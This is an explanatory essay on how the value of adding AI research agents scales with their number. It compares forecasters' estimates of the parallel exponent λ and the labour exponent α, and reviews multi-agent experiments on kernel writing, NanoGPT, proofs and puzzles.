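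The larger groups were also faster. On the same program, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, while eight agents took until the 90-minute check. If 16 times as many agents work three times as fast, λ is about 0.4, though this is rough because the checks were half an hour apart. Recreating a known program also differs from research, because the goal is clear from the start and agents can divide up the parts.

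Extra agents can be more useful when each has a separate task. *Argus* (2026) tested agents that search for evidence to answer difficult questions. Independent searchers soon found overlapping evidence, but when each one looked for a specific missing piece of evidence, accuracy kept rising up to 64 searchers. It rose with the logarithm of the number of searchers, so going from 32 to 64 added only about as much as going from one to two.

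In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran more than a thousand agents at once at Amazon to write kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on graphics chips. For each of 235 problems, a controlling agent read a record of all the correct kernels so far, chose one to improve or started a new design, and gave each worker agent one direction to try. The resulting kernels took first place on three public leaderboards in November 2026.

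The controlling agent beat a fixed search formula on 35 of 38 problems in the same amount of time. The two methods chose about equally well per attempt, but the controlling agent made 2.4 times as many correct attempts, which accounted for its advantage. Qu and colleagues concluded that the supply of reliable measurements limited progress more than the number of agents did. One repair to their software raised the number of kernels tested per hour 3.6-fold.

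They also kept slower kernels that Tan and colleagues' approach would have deleted. On the path to the best kernel for one problem, 76 of 270 steps brought no improvement or made the kernel slower. Some designs became faster only after further work, so keeping only the best program at each stage could have discarded programs that led to the best kernel.

Returns fell quickly even with this record. The first 2% of tested kernels produced 81% of the total gain over the first correct versions. Part of this decline was unavoidable because the hardware's maximum speed caps the score.

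Kernel writing is also unusually easy to divide and measure, because there are many separate problems and each attempt gets an automatic score. Most of the other tasks had automatic scores too. In open-ended research, a planner may have to wait much longer to learn whether a direction is good, and could misjudge the result. Even the largest of these experiments had only about four agents per problem, with a thousand agents on 235 problems, so it provides little evidence about what happens when thousands of agents crowd into the same few directions.

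## How large the penalty is for very large numbers of AI researchers

Forecasts of automated research involve far more copies than any experiment has put on one problem. Forethought imagines a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and cites a rough estimate that a further million-fold gain in effective compute might bring 1,000 times as many copies. The value of those extra copies depends on the parallel exponent λ. A thousandfold increase in copies is equivalent to multiplying labour by 16 if λ is 0.4, by 63 if it is 0.6, and by 251 if it is 0.8.

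### What a human estimate of λ contains

A λ estimated from human headcounts combines talent dilution, duplicated work and problem dilution. If each of these follows a power law, the exponents multiply:

measured λ = talent exponent × duplication exponent × problem exponent

Nobody has measured the three separately, so the values in this table are invented to show how they combine.

| Workforce | Talent | Duplication | Problems | λ | Effect of 1,000 times as many researchers |
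|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 66 times |
| Copies as varied as people | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 269 times |
| Copies with shared blind spots | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 42 times |

Copying a model sets the talent exponent to 1, which is a good reason to expect a higher λ for AI than for people. In the last row, though, the copies' similar ideas more than cancel that gain. Overlap lowers λ only if it gets worse as the group grows. If half of all work is repetition whether there are 100 copies or 100,000, output is halved at every size and λ stays the same.

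Another reason to expect a lower λ is that it may fall as the number of copies grows. Suppose λ is 0.7 for the first 30-fold increase in copies, roughly the range that human history covers, and 0.4 after that. A thousandfold increase in copies would then be worth a 44-fold increase in labour, compared with 126-fold if λ stayed at 0.7. An economist with data only from human history could not distinguish these two cases.

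### Where the numbers come from

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a λ of 0.7 and, unusually, accounts for talent separately. He thinks the number of people improving language models has roughly tripled each year, but their average quality has fallen, so ability-weighted labour has only doubled. With a λ of 0.7, that doubling makes the labour worth about 1.6 times as much each year (2^0.7). Measured by headcount alone, the same 1.6-fold gain comes from a tripling of staff, which implies a λ of about 0.44. The 0.7 figure is the one that applies to AI copies, because they don't get weaker as their number grows. On these numbers, talent dilution accounts for nearly half of the gap between 0.44 and proportional returns, where λ is 1.

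Greenblatt took the 0.7 from an earlier forecasting model by Tom Davidson rather than measuring it, and his figures for staff growth and quality are also guesses. Forethought has since used 0.6, but Davidson works there, so the two values are less independent than they look. Forethought justifies having a penalty at all with the old joke that nine women can't make a baby in a month, and says that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence its results.

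The pessimistic value of 0.4 comes from an online discussion of automated research. One participant used it, about the harshest penalty they had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering. Those studies would have been about human teams, so the figure may include some talent dilution.

Labour is also only one input to AI research, since researchers need experiment compute as well. Forethought therefore adds a labour exponent, α, and assumes that research input is proportional to

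labour^α × experiment compute^(1 − α)

It sets α at 0.5, on the assumption that half of software progress is attributable to labour. If the number of copies grows while experiment compute stays fixed, the pace of progress grows as the number of copies to the power p, where

p = λ × α = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

Doubling the copies then speeds up progress by 23%, and a thousandfold increase speeds it up about eightfold. In Forethought's simulations, p ranges from 0.15 to 0.6, so a thousandfold increase would speed up progress by a factor of between 2.8 and 63. If α is 0.5, a p of 0.6 would require a λ of 1.2, meaning that copies help each other more than they get in each other's way. A larger α would give the same p with a smaller λ.

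In these simulations, p affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, but r, the returns to research, determines which of the two happens. Forethought estimates r separately, using the historical record. With r at its median of 1.2, each doubling of software initially takes 3.4% less time than the one before if p is 0.3, and 6.7% less if p is 0.6. But the historical record comes from human researchers. If copies have a higher λ than those researchers, r should be proportionally higher for the copies, and progress would be more likely to accelerate.

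### Faster thinking and more copies

Forethought uses the same formula to compare the two changes in its imagined company. Having 30 times as many copies speeds up software progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Making every researcher think 30 times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together, the two changes make progress 15 times as fast.

The parallel penalty doesn't apply to speed, because a fast researcher still works on one thing at a time. Thirty copies starting work together have to choose 30 problems before any of them has learned anything. A single researcher who thinks 30 times as fast can do as much thinking in a day as the 30 copies, but chooses the second problem after seeing how the first turned out. That researcher won't repeat an experiment by accident and never has to take a poor problem because colleagues are busy with the good ones. At λ = 0.6, a laboratory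 would need about 290 times as many copies to match a 30-fold increase in speed. It would need 70 times as many at 0.8 and nearly 5,000 times as many at 0.4.

Faster researchers still need chips for their experiments, so the gain is 5.5 rather than 30. They also use up easy ideas sooner.

Forethought compares the formula's answer, that software progress would be 15 times faster, with the results of other rough methods. The overall estimates from the five AI researchers it interviewed imply a speed-up of about 10 times, and their separate estimates for each source of speed-up imply 28. A calculation based on the Slack poll about working with less compute gives 21. Forethought chose a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have taken some of the easy gains. The formula's 15 fits well among these figures, but nearly all of them are judgements about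 the same unfamiliar situation.

By contrast, in one recent experiment, adding a second agent improved results on one task more than doubling a single agent's working time. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran copies of a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, on long technical tasks. When the task was to classify the points in a network, a single agent averaged 52.0 out of 100 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours, the same total agent-hours as the twelve-hour run, raised the average by 5.4 points.

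Working for twelve hours is much like working for six hours at double speed, so extra speed would have helped this agent hardly at all. It had settled on an approach and had little left to try. The formula assumes that a fast researcher always has a useful next step, which is more plausible for a good human scientist than for an agent that stalls after a few hours. This is only one task with a fairly weak model, and Tan and colleagues found that clearing an agent's history can help it make progress again. But until agents can keep making progress on their own for long periods, the advantage of having faster researchers rather than more of them will be smaller than the formula suggests.

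### The argument about copies

In the discussion that produced the value of 0.4, participants considered an imagined company with 50 times as many researchers, all of them AIs that were more capable than its human staff and thought 50 times as fast. One participant objected that 1,000 research groups working in parallel might reach the same 20 insights 50 times each, and expected the work of managing the groups and combining their results to grow faster than the number of groups. If one group produces one insight and 1,000 groups produce 20 different ones, λ is about 0.43, which is close to the pessimistic value.

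According to the reply, the penalty might be severe, but the company's AIs would also be faster. Even at λ = 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is like making the existing ones about five times as fast, and the 50-fold increase in speed comes on top of that. This is a good answer to the claim that progress would barely speed up, but about 90% of the extra copies' labour is still lost at that exponent.

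Another participant wanted to replace competing intuitions with simple models of how research problems depend on one another. A deep, narrow tree of problems would leave little for extra workers to do, while a wide one would give them many ways around a difficult step. The person who defended the 0.4 figure doubted such models would add much, and preferred to look at how AI companies divide their research today and at what economists usually find. Both kinds of evidence come from human teams, so they can't settle how AI copies would behave.

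The exchange about cloning Ava, the talented researcher in the discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, concerns a different parameter, γ (gamma). It describes how research labour grows with the computing power available to run AI researchers. Kirk-Giannini is confident that γ is about 1, so that twice the effective compute supplies twice the labour. His critic replied that giving a chatbot twice as long to think doesn't make its answers twice as good, and that each fixed gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies of Ava could work on many tasks in parallel instead of all trying to improve one answer.

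The critic then asked whether five copies of ChatGPT would produce ideas five times as good for a research project. They almost certainly wouldn't, but this doesn't refute Kirk-Giannini's claim about labour. A thousand Avas can supply a thousand times Ava's labour, as γ = 1 implies, and still make only 63 times as much progress because they have similar ideas and good problems are scarce. A forecaster who accepts γ = 1 still has to choose a value for λ.

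Recent experience with large groups of agents gives the critic some support. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents, belonging to 35 human-run laboratories, wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks and reviewed each other's work. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The experiment broadly supported the common view that agents are good at finding mistakes but poor at finding new insights. The number of laboratories grew from one to five and then to 35, but people chose the research topics, so the experiment doesn't measure how much more a larger group would achieve on one problem.

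Adding more copies may also help less when the copies are more capable. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6-sol scored high but varied little from run to run, so extra runs added little. When the task was to write a computer-checked mathematical proof, one GPT-5.6-sol agent beat a team of ten Qwen agents. But eight Qwen teams could be run for the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, and the best of the eight teams scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for the best of the five agents. The stronger model would therefore have a lower λ on such a task, even though it is better for a single attempt.

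### Weak data behind the forecasts

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that existing data on returns to research are too flawed to settle whether AI progress would accelerate. Research effort is often measured by counting the papers published in a field, which leaves out contributions from other fields. For example, the residual connections in language models owe much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget, but it leaves out academic research. Since academic effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, including it would raise the estimated returns.

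The data on results are no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software quality, not a detailed record, so they had to assume steady progress. That assumption may have stopped holding when reasoning models arrived.

Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 show how much research effort depends on compute. Each year, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field roughly tripled. Ho and Whitfill put the exponent on compute at about two thirds because they guess that compute takes between 59% and 75% of research spending, and in a competitive market an input's share of spending should equal its exponent. With that exponent, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, so the returns to adding staff and compute together were just under 1.

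If only the number of AI researchers grows, just the remaining third of the exponent applies. Returns then fall to about 0.3, and the same correction brings all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for other kinds of AI software below 1. Forethought cut returns by only a quarter to correct for fixed compute. If it had cut them to a third at that step, its final estimate would also have been below 1.

The choice of α matters about as much as the choice of λ. Greenblatt guesses that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work 2.5 times more slowly, which gives an α of 0.6. The table shows how much faster software progress would be with 1,000 times as many copies and the same experiment compute.

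| Labour exponent (α) | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third (Ho and Whitfill) | 2.5 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 0.5 (Forethought) | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 0.6 (Greenblatt) | 5 times | 12 times | 28 times |

The highest figure is 11 times the lowest, and each row and column is based on someone's judgement. Even the highest is less than 3% of a proportional return. The formula also assumes that labour can always partly make up for missing compute, and the returns would be even lower if it can't.

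Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of the same records. They suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they discover, which would measure the exponent on compute directly.

### Testing larger and larger groups

A similar experiment could measure λ. Trammell suggests having increasingly large groups of agents try to train NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently. Researchers could see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. They could then give the agents better coordination tools and see whether that size increases.

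If 1,000 agents share the chips that ten agents had, the experiment would measure p, which includes the effect of the compute shortage. If each agent has its own chips, the result would be closer to λ. Timing how long each group takes to reach the same target would prevent rising difficulty from affecting the comparison. If ten times as many agents reach it four times as fast, λ is about 0.6.

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published exactly this test. Several published experiments used NanoGPT or a closely related model, but they varied other things. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) described two weeks in which Codex and Claude Code ran about 10,000 experiments on the model's optimizer, the procedure that adjusts its weights. They cut the number of training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. This 2% improvement took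 about 14,000 hours on high-end chips, so this part of the problem may have few easy gains left, and a large group could do badly on it for that reason alone.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, varied spending. It estimated that a further 1% improvement in NanoGPT training costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and that people became more cost-effective than the agents it tested once the budget passed a point somewhere between zero and $3,000. Tan and colleagues varied the number of agents on a related language-model task but kept the total budget fixed. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) includes a task on choosing NanoGPT's training data. It gives each agent in a team the same two hours as the baseline system, so the team does more work in total, as Trammell's test requires.

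The study closest in method is by Wang and colleagues, who studied up to 100 agents on 12 tasks, giving each agent 12 hours. The tasks included speeding up programs for graphics chips and finding security flaws in a browser. When the agents worked separately and only the best result counted, 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that 100 did.

Much of this flattening comes from taking the best score among independent agents. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 agents is expected to score 2.5 standard deviations above the average agent, and the best of 10,000 only 3.9. Adding agents this way produces more attempts at the same task, and no agent's result helps another.

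Putting all the agents in one team with a shared forum did not solve the problem. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten, scored by the best team's result, beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. They also beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, with an average score 27% higher. Small teams let agents build on each other's discoveries, and keeping the teams apart preserves some variety. The best arrangement therefore changes with the number of agents, and an experiment that only enlarged one team would find a lower λ than a well-organised laboratory could achieve.

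*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. A team of agents that communicated through a shared folder solved as many puzzles as four times that number of independent agents, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. A constant fourfold advantage would leave λ unchanged, but a growing one means communication raises λ. Independent agents could do better when compute was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress, both of which are common in research.

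Communication can also save time. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to work as an organisation of up to nine agents. Across 12 benchmarks, these organisations performed as well as a single agent that produced the same amount of text, and their estimated running time was about a third as long. If all nine agents were at work, that implies a λ of about 0.5. The benchmarks covered tasks such as mathematical proofs and financial analysis, which didn't require waiting for long experiments.

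A value of λ measured on a small group may not hold for a much larger one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the decline appeared only between 64 and 100 agents, so a pilot with ten would have missed it. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small pilot how many agents in a larger group would contribute independent evidence, and whether that number has a ceiling. Such an estimate could still be an easy first step for Trammell's test.

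The largest groups are inside AI companies. According to Zarov and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 describes teams of one to 100 agents working on 24-hour tasks, with scores that rose by less and less as the teams grew. OpenAI used about 10,000 concurrent agents to produce the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Despite this success, the writer Ramez Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) is a sceptical account of whether such swarms will bring dramatic gains. OpenAI's researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on and carried insights from one group to another. They never tried the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much more useful 10,000 agents were than one.
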